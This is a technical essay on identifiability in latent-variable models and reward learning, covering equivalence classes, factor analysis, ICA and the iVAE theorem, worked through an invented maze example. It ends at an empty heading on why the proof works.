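# Equivalence classes left open by identifiability theorems and what they permit

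## Hidden variables and what an identifiability theorem leaves undetermined

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that is assumed to generate the observed data. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give two examples: the biological processes behind the expression levels of a cell's genes, and the content and style behind the pixels of an image. The analyst wants to recover the latent variables from the observed data but does not know the rule that connects them.

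That unknown rule is the mixing function, a map f from latent variables z to observations x = f(z), usually plus some noise. Many papers call it the generator or the decoder. An encoder is a learned map from an observation x to an estimate ẑ of its latent variables. An identifiability theorem specifies how closely ẑ must match z once the model perfectly fits unlimited data. The match is almost never complete, because usually a whole set of solutions fits equally well however much data there is. This set is the equivalence class. Even with such a theorem, someone who has recovered a variable must still decide what to call it and what to use it for. This decision comes up more often than it used to. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that researchers who study the internals of neural networks now regard identifiability as a prerequisite for interpreting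 learned features reliably.

From here on, we use an invented example in which an agent plays a timed maze game. The maze contains a coin and an exit. Everything recorded about the agent depends on three hidden numbers, which are its closeness to the coin (c), its closeness to the exit (e) and the time left (t). At some moment the true state (c, e, t) is (2, 5, 1), in arbitrary units. An encoder trained on the recordings also returns three numbers for that moment, and we want to know whether one of them is the closeness to the coin.

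### A claim about models and unlimited data

In the textbook definition, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each parameter value, and it is identifiable if no two values produce the same distribution of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a tossed coin. If the model's only parameter is the probability of heads, infinitely many tosses reveal it, so the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can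 distinguish them and the model is not identifiable.

A better estimation algorithm does not help, because the problem is in the model. The tosses do determine the ratio of μ to σ, and the equivalence class is the set of all pairs (μ, σ) with the same ratio. A careful analyst therefore reports the ratio but not the mean.

An identifiability theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not guarantee what can be learned from ten thousand recordings, or even ten million. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), whose framework in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* organizes most of what follows, list inference from finite data as an important problem they have not solved.

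### Translating between two perfect fits

For latent variables it helps to describe the equivalence class by maps of the latent space. Imagine two laboratories that fit the same kind of model to the same endless recordings of the maze agent. The first ends up with a mixing function f₁ and a prior p₁, the prior being the distribution that the model assigns to the latent variables. The second ends up with f₂ and p₂. Take a point in the first laboratory's latent space, push it through f₁ to get an observation, and pull that observation back through the inverse of f₂. The result is a point in the second laboratory's latent space:

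T = f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁

When both fits imply the same distribution of observations, T is an indeterminacy transformation, which translates one laboratory's code into the other's. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the two fits imply the same distribution of observations exactly when T carries p₁ onto p₂, and that each pair of fits has only one such transformation, apart from differences on a set of probability zero.

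If the model is unrestricted, every invertible map of the latent space is an indeterminacy transformation. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) show this in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* by replacing z with ξ(z), for any invertible map ξ, and the mixing function f with f ∘ ξ⁻¹. The observations don't change because ξ⁻¹ cancels ξ. All identifiability therefore comes from restrictions on the mixing functions and priors the analyst admits.

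The dictionary picture requires that the mixing function send different latent states to different observations, that all admissible mixing functions cover the same set of observations, and that the noise never turn two different noiseless distributions into the same observed one. Additive Gaussian noise meets the last condition. Yes-or-no observations of continuous latent variables mostly fail it, because if each latent state only sets the probability of a "yes", the data determine only the average of that probability, not how it varies. Zhang and colleagues allow binary and count data, so they could not assume the dictionary picture and had to prove, for their own discrete model, that every rival solution is a relabelling of latent states.

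So far the dictionary links one laboratory to another, and neither needs to be right. To conclude anything about the *true* closeness to the coin, we must also assume that the latent variables exist and that the real process belongs to the model family. We can then treat the real process like another laboratory's model, with T translating the true variables into the recovered ones. Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge that this is a philosophical commitment, without which a theorem guarantees only agreement between analysts.

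### Factor analysis and linear ICA

Two old linear models show how much the restrictions matter. In factor analysis, the observations are x = Bz + ε, a matrix times the latent factors plus noise. The prior is fixed in advance as a standard Gaussian, with independent factors of mean zero and variance one. If we rotate the factors by an orthogonal matrix U and replace B with BUᵀ, the observations do not change, because (BUᵀ)(Uz) = Bz. The rotated factors Uz also have the same prior as z, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin. In the maze, one such rotation sends (c, e, t) to (0.6c + 0.8e, −0.8c + 0.6e, t), so the state (2, 5, 1) becomes (5.2, 1.4, 1). Both triples are the same distance from the origin, since their squares add up to 30. The rotated model fits equally well, but its first two recovered numbers each mix coin and exit.

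Linear independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear mixing and the independence of the latent variables but requires them to be non-Gaussian, which removes the rotational ambiguity. The intuition comes from the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can recover the original components by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the observations.

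Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a short proof, which is worth following because it covers both models at once. Suppose that an orthogonal matrix U turns independent components s into another independent set y = Us. (Rescaling everything to unit variance guarantees that U is orthogonal.) Because the entries of y are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, and so every mixed second derivative is zero. Written out, this means that the matrix

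U · diag(d₁, …, dₙ) · Uᵀ

is diagonal at every point, where dᵢ is the second derivative of the log density of the i-th component of s. For unit-variance Gaussians every dᵢ equals −1, the product is minus the identity whatever U may be, and any rotation passes. For non-Gaussian components the dᵢ vary from point to point, so one can pick a point at which they all differ. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has eigenvectors that are unique up to order and sign, and for a diagonal matrix those eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. So U can only reorder the components and flip their signs. Undo the rescaling to unit variance, and the size of each component is open as well. Order, sign and scale are what linear ICA leaves undetermined.

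ICA has an ambiguity of scale that factor analysis lacks, even though ICA is supposed to be the better identified of the two.

### Why the two models differ

Xi and Bloem-Reddy resolve the puzzle with their Theorem 2.2. Let A(F) be the set of all maps of the form f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁ that one can build from the admissible mixing functions, and let A(P) be the set of all invertible maps that carry some admissible prior onto another, or onto itself. Then the indeterminacy transformations of the model are exactly the maps that belong to both:

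A(model) = A(F) ∩ A(P)

In both linear models, A(F) is the set of invertible matrices, so the models differ only in A(P). Factor analysis allows a single prior, the standard Gaussian, so A(P) contains only maps that preserve it. Doubling a factor would raise its variance from one to four, so the scale of the factors is determined. The intersection of A(F) and A(P) consists of rotations and reflections. ICA allows every prior with independent non-Gaussian components. Doubling a component turns one such prior into another, so scale remains undetermined, but rotations are excluded because they make the components dependent.

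The same reasoning shows why nonlinear mixing leaves more undetermined. Many nonlinear maps preserve a standard Gaussian. In the plane, one such map rotates each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Factor analysis rules out this twist because its mixing is linear and no matrix can produce the twist, but nonlinear mixing allows it. The ICA prior has the same weakness, since stretching each component by its own nonlinear function leaves the components independent. In nonlinear ICA, this ambiguity remains even in the favourable cases.

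The ambiguity can therefore be reduced by restricting either the mixing functions or the priors, though each restriction usually has a visible drawback. Statisticians have long made factor analysis identifiable by admitting only lower triangular matrices B with positive diagonal entries, because the only rotation compatible with that shape is the identity. But this defines the first factor as whatever drives the first observed feature, which, as Moran and Aragam point out, makes little sense when the first few features have no special status. The analyst can instead keep the mixing linear and fix a non-Gaussian prior with three asymmetric components, no two of them alike even in mirror image. Any swap, flip or stretch would change this prior, so only the identity remains, which Xi and Bloem-Reddy call strong identifiability. The order and scale then come from the analyst's choice of prior,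 however, and they acknowledge that how to make that choice is unresolved. Conversely, allowing the factors any mean and covariance brings back every affine map (an invertible matrix plus a shift). It is therefore standard to normalize the latent variables before asking what else the data determine, as *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) does.

When the latent variables are discrete, we can count the relabellings that remain possible. If the three maze variables are reduced to yes-or-no versions (near the coin, near the exit, short of time), there are eight possible states. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the first step of the proof leaves only the 8! = 40,320 relabellings of these states. Nearly all of them are useless because they do not preserve the three separate variables. A condition on which variables affect which observations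 (roughly, the observations that one variable affects must never be a subset of those that another affects) cuts the number to 48, the ways of reordering three variables and swapping yes and no within each. A further assumption, that each observed response is higher when all its latent causes are present than when any is missing, rules out the swaps and leaves only the six orders of the three variables. The result holds for all but a negligible set of parameter values. This is a strong result for the maze, but it does not determine which of the three variables is the coin.

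### The main classes, and one state seen through each

Most theorems in this literature establish identifiability up to one of a few equivalence classes. Joshi and colleagues write these classes as conditions on the map from true to recovered variables, which is the mixing function followed by the encoder. In the table, R is a permutation matrix, which reorders the variables; D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal; L is any invertible matrix; b is a constant vector; and each hⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. The block form follows *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The variables are divided into groups, and Ψ is an invertible map that may mix the variables within a group in any way. Here coin and exit form one group and time forms the other.

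| Class | General form | One member, applied to (c, e, t) | (2, 5, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | ẑ = RDz | (−e, 3t, 2c) | (−5, 3, 4) |
| Elementwise | ẑⱼ = hⱼ(zₖ), a different k for each j | (t³ + t, c³, −e) | (2, 8, −5) |
| Affine | ẑ = Lz + b | (c + e, c − e, c + t + 1) | (7, −3, 4) |
| Block | ẑ in a block = Ψ(z in the matching block) | (c + e, e + (c + e)², −t) | (7, 54, −1) |

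These classes are only partly ordered from strong to weak. Permutation and scaling is the smallest class and is contained in both the elementwise and the affine class, but neither of those contains the other. Cubing a coordinate is elementwise but not affine, and adding coin to exit is affine but not elementwise. The two classes share only the maps that reorder, scale and shift the variables. An elementwise theorem keeps the variables separate but leaves the spacing of their values undetermined, whereas an affine theorem allows the variables to be mixed, but only linearly, so one matrix could undo the mixing. Blocks of size one give the elementwise class. Larger blocks allow every elementwise map that keeps the groups together, along with many others, and a single block containing all the variables allows every invertible map.

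Papers define "strong" and "weak" identifiability differently, so the formula for what a theorem leaves undetermined is a better guide than the adjective. In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) call a representation strongly identifiable when it is unique up to reordering, scaling and a shift, and weakly identifiable when it is unique up to a linear map plus a constant. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call identifiability strong only when nothing is left undetermined, and weak otherwise. In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) describe recovery up to order alone as the gold standard, because many applications can do without the original indices. Theorems that also recover a causal graph among the latent variables leave ambiguities about the graph itself, which these formulas do not cover.

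Someone who has only the encoder sees the last column but not the third. In the first row, the third number is twice the closeness to the coin, but nothing in the recordings shows that this number is the coin's. In the elementwise row, the first number is 2, which equals the true closeness to the coin, but it represents the clock, and the coin is represented by the 8. In the affine row, all three numbers depend on the coin and none depends on it alone. In the block row, the clock has its own number, with the sign reversed, and the first two numbers determine closeness to the coin only when taken together. These differences matter only if the intended use gives different results for different members of the class. But calling a number "the coin variable" is a claim that goes beyond any single use, so we also need to know which of these twelve numbers, if any, can be called that.

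## How to test whether an ambiguity matters for a given use

Suppose the two laboratories, whose models both fit the maze recordings perfectly, use them for the same purpose and get different answers. More recordings cannot show which answer is right, so we will call a use safe if it gives the same result for every member of the equivalence class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call such a use an identifiable task. Some uses are safe even when much of the model is undetermined, while others are unsafe because their results change with the choice of units.

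### The criterion in symbols

A task, in their sense, has two steps. The analyst selects some points in the latent space, usually by encoding observations, and then computes a result from those points. Let θ = (f, p) be a fitted model, with its mixing function and its prior, and let x be the observations at hand. We write s(θ, x) for the selected points and r for the function that computes the result. By Definition 3 of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, the task is identifiable at θ if

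r(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = r(θ′, x, s(θ′, x))

for all x and for every model θ′ that implies the same distribution of observations as θ.

Nobody can check all the rival models one at a time. Proposition 3.1 makes the check manageable by means of the indeterminacy transformations T. Applying T to θ gives a rival model Tθ, whose mixing function is f ∘ T⁻¹ and whose prior is what p becomes after T has moved every latent point. Every rival arises in this way, so it is enough to show that no T changes the result. Two equations together guarantee this:

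s(Tθ, x) = T(s(θ, x))

r(θ, x, z) = r(Tθ, x, T(z))

The upper equation requires the selected points to move with the translation. The lower one requires the result to be the same whichever laboratory's code we use for the points. Encoding an observation always satisfies the upper equation, because the inverse of f ∘ T⁻¹ sends x to T(f⁻¹(x)), but typing in a number by hand generally does not satisfy it.

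### Setting, shifting and testing for independence

Suppose the first laboratory's coin coordinate is always twice the second's, and the two models otherwise agree. In our running state, the coordinate is 4 in the first laboratory's model and 2 in the second's. Each laboratory sets the coordinate to 4 and generates an observation. The first gets the original scene, but the second gets a scene in which the agent is much closer to the coin. As Xi and Bloem-Reddy put it, the chosen value has no inherent meaning in either model.

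Because the mixing functions are one-to-one, the two scenes agree only if T leaves the chosen point unchanged. Doubling leaves zero unchanged, so setting the coordinate to zero would have worked here. If the class also allows an added constant, as the affine class does, zero is no better than four. A safer approach is to take the value from the data, for instance by giving the coin coordinate its value in recording 17. Both laboratories then generate the same scene, even if one laboratory's coordinate is the cube of the other's, provided both know which coordinate to change.

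Shifting a latent variable is a popular way to show that a representation is disentangled, meaning that each coordinate captures a separate factor. The analyst encodes an observation, adds a fixed amount to one coordinate and looks at what the model generates. With our two laboratories, moving the first one's coordinate from 4 to 5 corresponds to moving the second one's from 2 to 2.5, so a shift of 1 in the first model is a shift of 0.5 in the second. If one coordinate were the cube of the other, the conversion rate would vary. Adding 1 to the cube would move the closeness from 1 to about 1.26, but from 2 only to about 2.08.

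In general, let u be the unit vector along the shifted coordinate and δ the size of the shift. The laboratories agree only if

T(z + δu) = T(z) + δu

Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that if this equation must hold for every observation, every coordinate and every δ, then T can only be a translation, which adds a constant vector. The equation implies that the difference T(z) − z does not change when we shift z along any coordinate. Such shifts lead from any point to any other, so the difference is the same everywhere. All four classes in the table above contain maps that are not translations, so none of them makes fixed shifts safe in this sense.

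The condition is much weaker if the analyst only ever shifts one coordinate. Take T(c, e, t) = (c + e, e, t), which turns (2, 5, 1) into (7, 5, 1). The first recovered number is now entangled, since it depends on both coin and exit. Add 1 to it all the same. The result, (8, 5, 1), translates back to (3, 5, 1), which is exactly what adding 1 to the true closeness to the coin would have given. Adding 1 to the second number goes wrong, although that number *is* the closeness to the exit: (7, 6, 1) translates back to (1, 6, 1), so the agent has moved away from the coin as well. Whether we can read a variable off a coordinate and whether we can change the variable by shifting that coordinate are separate questions. (A full affine class contains many other maps besides this one, so an affine theorem alone would not make the shift safe.)

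Analysts can also make shifts easier to compare by measuring them in standard deviations of the recovered coordinate. A shift of one standard deviation is the same change in both laboratories if their codes differ only by a positive factor and a constant. If the codes differ in sign, the shift goes in opposite directions, and if one code is the cube of the other, the two shifts generally don't match.

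An independence test can work despite far more ambiguity. Suppose we want to know whether an agent's speed causes its number of collisions or the reverse. In the method that Xi and Bloem-Reddy discuss, we fit a nonlinear ICA model with two independent latent variables to the pair. If speed causes collisions, then speed is independent of the latent variable for collisions, say the slipperiness of the floor. A laboratory that recovers the cube of slipperiness will reach the same conclusion as one that recovers slipperiness itself, because two variables are independent exactly when all functions of one are independent of all functions of the other. The task is therefore identifiable under elementwise ambiguity. Reordering the latent variables could lead a laboratory to test the wrong one, but this kind of causal discovery has its own way of finding the correct order.

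Mixing does matter, since slipperiness plus speed depends on speed. The choice of test matters too. Two variables can be uncorrelated even though one is correlated with the cube of the other, so a laboratory that tests only for correlation may get a different result if a variable is cubed, even though cubing can't change whether the variables are independent.

So a theorem can be sufficient for one use but not for another. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose a minimal class for each of several uses of language-model internals: affine for binary classification, blockwise for steering, and elementwise for editing a single piece of knowledge. They offer this as a research agenda and leave open which classes suffice in practice.

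### The same test for reward functions

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same criterion for a different hidden object, the reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent can take. Reward learning tries to infer this function from data such as demonstrations or a person's comparisons, but many reward functions usually fit the data equally well.

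Skalse and colleagues treat the data source and the application as two functions of the reward function R. The data source d returns what a learner would observe with unlimited data, and the application a returns what the user wants to compute. Each of them sorts all possible reward functions into groups that give the same output. This sorting is the function's invariance partition. The data suffice for the application when every group of d lies inside a single group of a, or in symbols

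d ⪯ a if and only if d(R₁) = d(R₂) implies a(R₁) = a(R₂) for all R₁ and R₂.

In this case, mathematicians say that the partition of d refines the partition of a. Definition 3 has the same structure. Models that imply the same distribution of observations form a group, and a task is identifiable when its result never varies within a group.

Four candidate reward functions for the maze show how this works. Each gives one reward for the coin, another for the exit, and zero for neither.

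| Reward function | Coin | Exit | Preferred item | A sure coin or an even chance of the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 2 | 3 | exit | sure coin |
| R₂ | 4 | 6 | exit | sure coin |
| R₃ | 1 | 3 | exit | even chance |
| R₄ | 3 | 2 | coin | sure coin |

If the data only reveal which item the agent prefers, they put R₁, R₂ and R₃ in one group and R₄ in another. That is enough to fetch the agent its favourite item. It is not enough to decide the gamble, because R₃ and R₁ share a group and disagree. Skalse and colleagues find the same failure in general: error-free comparisons reveal only an order, which is insufficient for computing an optimal policy in an environment with chance in it. (The full catalogue of changes to a reward function that each kind of data leaves open is a longer story, which we take up with goal variables.)

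Now suppose that we also observe the agent's answer to the gamble. This source groups R₁, R₂ and R₄ together and separates R₃. Neither source refines the other, and combining them leaves only R₁ and R₂ indistinguishable. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone when neither refines the other. They also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity, so post-processing cannot help. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for an application, everything derived from it is too.

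An ambiguity that doesn't matter for a use in one environment can matter for the same use in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability, and the data reveal only the action's average reward. Rewards of 1 and 1 then look the same as rewards of 0 and 2, and the difference is harmless in this environment. If the agent moves to an environment where the action always leads to the second square, it gets 1 under the first pair of rewards and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any value you choose, some reward function that was indistinguishable from the true one gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the square the agent lands on, but it is a good reason to specify the environment along with the use.

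*Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) restates the criterion for hidden states whose effect on the observations is known, and notes that the underlying mathematical fact is standard. In its example, a camera views a corridor in an idealized model with no texture, motion or known scale. Corridors of different depths produce the same image, so any task that must tell those depths apart fails. If two such states are equally likely and require different answers, every method is wrong half the time. Repeating the observation does not help, as with the simulated coin, but changing it, for example by moving the camera, might.

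Jiao and colleagues also distinguish worst-case error from average error. Two indistinguishable states may require different answers without adding to the average error, if such conflicts have probability zero. Our criterion covers the worst case. We usually can't average over rival *models*, because nobody has a credible probability distribution over them.

### Distances that survive when coordinates do not

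One can also look for quantities that are safe by construction, rather than start from a use and ask whether it is safe. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, do this for distances between latent points, which in their experience matter more to scientists than the coordinates.

Two maze states differ only in closeness to the coin, c, which is 1 in one and 2 in the other. A laboratory that uses c measures a distance of 1 between them, while a laboratory that uses c³ measures 7. Each laboratory could instead draw a path between the two points, decode every point on it and measure the length of the resulting path in the space of observations. Both models decode to the same set of observations, so each path in one latent space has a counterpart of the same length in the other. The length of the shortest such path, called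 the geodesic distance, is therefore the same for both laboratories. Syrota and colleagues prove this for geodesic distances, angles and volumes, and show that straight-line distances in the latent space can be identifiable only if the decoded surface is flat.

The theorem doesn't require labels or independent latent variables. Beyond what the dictionary picture requires, it needs smooth mixing functions on a closed and bounded latent space, and every small move in that space must change the observation. Syrota and colleagues say that diffusion models and normalizing flows meet these conditions. An ordinary variational autoencoder may not, because its decoder can send two latent points to the same observation.

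They tested the idea by training 30 models from different random starts and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. One experiment used handwritten digits and a model that met all the assumptions. The other used photographs of faces and an ordinary variational autoencoder. In both, geodesic distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did. The reported p-values of 1.00 provide little evidence for this, because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less. The evidence is the size of the t-statistics, −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces. The geodesic distances still varied, although the theorem, which assumes perfect fits, implies that they should all be equal.

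To use a geodesic distance, someone must choose how to measure distance between observations, and two laboratories that choose differently will disagree again. If we compare maze recordings pixel by pixel, a change in lighting may affect the distance more than the coin does. Each distance also requires its own numerical optimization. A geodesic distance does not show *which* variable changed, so it can't help find the coin. An invariant distance can also be almost useless even though it is identifiable, such as one Syrota and colleagues mention that equals 1 whenever two points differ.

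### Three demands of naming

At the end of the last section we had twelve recovered numbers and wanted to know which of them, if any, we could call the coin variable. Naming a recovered number involves three demands:

- **Separation:** the number depends on closeness to the coin and on no other latent variable.
- **Assignment:** we know that this number, and not its neighbour, is the one that belongs to the coin.
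- **Orientation:** we know whether a higher number means closer or farther.

| Change of code | Example | Separation | Assignment | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | (c, e) becomes (e, c) | kept | lost | kept |
| Increasing function of one variable | c becomes 2c or c³ | kept | kept | kept |
| Decreasing function of one variable | c becomes −c | kept | kept | lost |
| Mixing, linear or within a block | (c, e) becomes (c + e, c − e) | lost | no single variable to assign | no single direction |

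A continuous invertible function of one real variable either always rises or always falls, so the maps allowed by an elementwise theorem with continuous maps either preserve or reverse the order of each variable's values. Orientation is a bigger problem for discrete variables with more than two values, because a relabelling can put the values in any order.

Of the twelve numbers, only 2c and c³ depend on the coin alone. Both have the right orientation, but the same two classes also contain −2c and −c³, in any position in the list. Someone with only the encoder and the recordings therefore cannot identify any of the twelve as the coin variable. They would need outside information, such as a few recordings in which we know where the agent stood.

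Joshi and colleagues rightly argue that calling one coordinate "speech" and another "music" is unstable if an equally good solution blends the two. Once only elementwise ambiguity remains, each coordinate tracks a single variable, but which variable, and in which direction, is still open, so their claim that each coordinate's meaning is then fixed needs qualification.

Some earlier work on interpretable models builds these further demands into the definition. *GlanceNets* (2022) counts a representation as interpretable only if it shares its semantics, or nearly so, with the user's own concepts, which makes interpretability strictly stronger than disentanglement. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes how a person could transfer a familiar concept's name to the matching recovered variable by turning a knob that controls the concept and watching the variable. If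 the variable carries no information about other concepts and always moves in a consistent direction, even downward, the person can work out that the two encode the same thing. The procedure settles assignment and orientation, but only for someone who already has a knob for the familiar concept.

Naming is not consistently harder or easier than other uses. We could name c³ once we had an outside fact, but adding a fixed amount to it does not change c by a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the entangled number c + e could not be called the coin variable, but shifting it changed only the coin.

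### If there are no true latent variables

Separation again requires the philosophical assumption that the latent variables exist. This is easy to accept for a maze, but less so for concepts inside a neural network, which may have no true list of latent variables.

Joshi and colleagues take this objection seriously. They call the idea of one privileged set of latent variables Platonic and offer a structuralist reading instead, in which latent variables are coordinates we choose for convenience, much as we can describe the same figure in Cartesian or polar coordinates. An identifiability theorem then supports claims only about what all the equivalent solutions have in common. The task criterion suits this view because it compares one laboratory's result with another's, not with the truth. It requires every equivalent fit to give the same answer about whether speed is independent of a latent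 variable, or how far apart two states are along the data surface, and we can check that without believing in a true set of coordinates.

I think the reply works for uses like these, but agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because two laboratories that share a wrong model family can agree perfectly on a wrong answer. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this risk for reward learning, where the usual models assume that people demonstrate tasks optimally or with one specific kind of error, which real people rarely do.

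The reply is incomplete for naming, because we can't get the word "coin" from agreement between fits, however close. But we can follow *GlanceNets* and take a name to refer to a concept the user already has, rather than to a true generating variable. Calling a number "the coin variable" then means that it matches what people mean by closeness to the coin. We can test that against cases people have judged, whether or not such a variable exists in nature or in the network.

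## Variables recovered one by one, up to order, sign and reparameterization

When the mixing function is nonlinear, elementwise recovery is usually the best result available for naming variables, because each recovered number depends on only one true variable. Linear ICA gives a stronger result by assuming that the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, but with nonlinear mixing these assumptions leave the variables almost entirely unidentified.

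### Independent, yet still mixed

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing functions. To construct one, suppose closeness to the coin and closeness to the exit are independent, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 10.

1. Turn each variable into a standard Gaussian. Replace every value by its percentile, and then by the point at which a standard Gaussian has that percentile. In symbols this is Φ⁻¹(F(z)), where F is the variable's cumulative distribution function and Φ is the Gaussian one.
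2. Rotate the pair. Independent standard Gaussians remain independent standard Gaussians under any rotation.
3. Reverse the first step for each new number, using F⁻¹(Φ(·)), so that both are again spread evenly between 0 and 10.

In the state with coin 2 and exit 5, the percentiles are 20 and 50, or −0.84 and 0 on the Gaussian scale. The rotation from the factor analysis example turns these into −0.50 and 0.67, and the last step gives 3.1 and 7.5. If the agent moves closer to the exit, from 5 to 8, while its closeness to the coin stays at 2, the same steps give 5.7 and 8.8. The first new number rises from 3.1 to 5.7 although the coin variable hasn't changed, so it is entangled. But the two new numbers are independent and have exactly the same distributions as the originals, and a mixing function that first undoes the three steps produces the same recordings.

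Non-Gaussianity helped in the linear case because no matrix can turn independent non-Gaussian variables into independent Gaussian ones, but a nonlinear function applied to each variable separately can.

The more general version doesn't require the original variables to be independent. For any two recorded quantities, such as the agent's speed and the number of steps it takes, we can keep the speed and replace the number of steps by its percentile among recordings with the same speed. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every speed, so it is independent of speed, and the two numbers together determine the original pair. Speed therefore qualifies as an independent component, but the number of steps would have qualified if we had kept that instead. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) rightly calls this absurd, since any observed variable could pass as a component.

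Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that almost the same trick can make a model strongly identifiable. They fix the prior and allow only increasing triangular mixing functions, in which the first observation depends only on the first latent variable, the second on the first two, and so on. Only one such function maps a given prior to a given distribution of observations, so nothing is left undetermined. But, as with the triangular matrices in factor analysis, the result depends on which observation comes first. If the maze recordings are videos, the first latent variable is just a pixel on a different scale, so a variable can be uniquely determined without being worth naming.

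### What an auxiliary variable adds

The usual remedy is to observe another quantity u, called an auxiliary variable, such as a time index, a class label or an environment. In our example, u is the level of the maze game. All levels share one mixing function, but the distributions of the latent variables differ between levels.

A rival solution must now fit every level with the same change of code. In the notation of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, the indeterminacy transformations are

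A(F) ∩ A(P₁) ∩ A(P₂) ∩ …

with one set of priors for each level. An extra level can remove transformations from this intersection but can never add any.

Suppose that the coin variable c and the exit variable e are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and that both have variance 1 in level 1. The rotated variables 0.6c + 0.8e and −0.8c + 0.6e are then also independent, so level 1 cannot rule out the rotation. In level 2, c has variance 4 and e still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated variables is now −0.48 × 4 + 0.48 × 1 = −1.44, so they are dependent and the rotation is ruled out. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and level 2 would not have ruled out the rotation either. So the levels must change the variables in different ways, and we need to know how many such levels are enough.

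### The iVAE theorem

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, answer this for a model they call the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE. (A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns an encoder and a mixing function together.) Observations are x = f(z) + ε, and within each environment the n latent variables are independent, with density

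p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) )

Each latent variable has k functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, which are the same in every environment. Their weights λᵢⱼ(u) change with the environment. Qᵢ is a fixed factor, and Zᵢ(u) normalizes the distribution. If the latent variables are Gaussians whose mean and variance both change, the statistics are z and z², so k is 2. If the mean stays at zero and only the variance changes, z² is enough and k is 1.

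Theorem 1 has four conditions:

- The Fourier transform of the noise density is nonzero almost everywhere.
- The mixing function f sends different latent states to different noiseless observations.
- The statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and those of each variable are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
- There are nk + 1 distinct values u₀, …, uₙₖ of the auxiliary variable for which the matrix L, whose columns are the differences λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀), is invertible.

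Let f̃ and T̃ belong to a second model that implies the same distribution of observations in every environment. Then there is an invertible matrix A and a constant vector b such that

T(f⁻¹(x)) = A · T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + b

A may still mix the variables. If the statistic is z², the square of the coin variable could still be a weighted sum of the squares of two recovered numbers. Two further theorems reduce A to a permutation, apart from mixing among statistics of the same variable. When k is at least 2, it is enough that the statistics are twice differentiable and that f has all its second-order cross derivatives. When k is 1, the statistic must be non-monotonic (neither always rising nor always falling), and f must have continuous partial derivatives. In both cases, each recovered variable is an invertible function of one true variable.

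However, A cannot be reduced to a permutation if the latent variables are Gaussians of fixed, equal variance and only their means change. Rotating the latent variables and their means by the same matrix gives an equally good model with independent Gaussians in every environment. Even a hundred levels that shifted only the average closeness to the coin and to the exit would not rule out these rotations.

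| What changes between levels, for three Gaussian variables | Statistics | Levels required | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | z and z² | 7 | elementwise |
| Variance only, with mean zero | z² | 4 | elementwise |
| Mean only, with equal variances | z | 4 | linear |

The number of levels is easy to check, but a real application could fail because L is not invertible. Khemakhem and colleagues give an example with two variables whose variances are u and u². Levels with u equal to 1, 2 and 3 then have variances (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and L is invertible. If the variances were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), L would not be invertible, and adding more levels with equal variances would not help. They point out that weights generated randomly and independently satisfy the condition almost surely. But a designer chooses the maze levels, and making each level a bit bigger than the last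 may spread out every variable in the same proportion.

Some of the other assumptions can be relaxed. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that the equation with the matrix A follows from the exponential form of the prior alone, so it doesn't require independent latent variables. In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem and colleagues extend the stronger results to latent variables that depend on each other, as long as the environment acts on each variable separately. That matters for a maze in which the coin often lies near the exit. The original publication of the iVAE theorem also claimed an extension to discrete observations, but a corrigendum withdrew the claim because of an error in the proof. The reported experiments still suggest that recovery is possible for discrete observations.

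### Why the proof works

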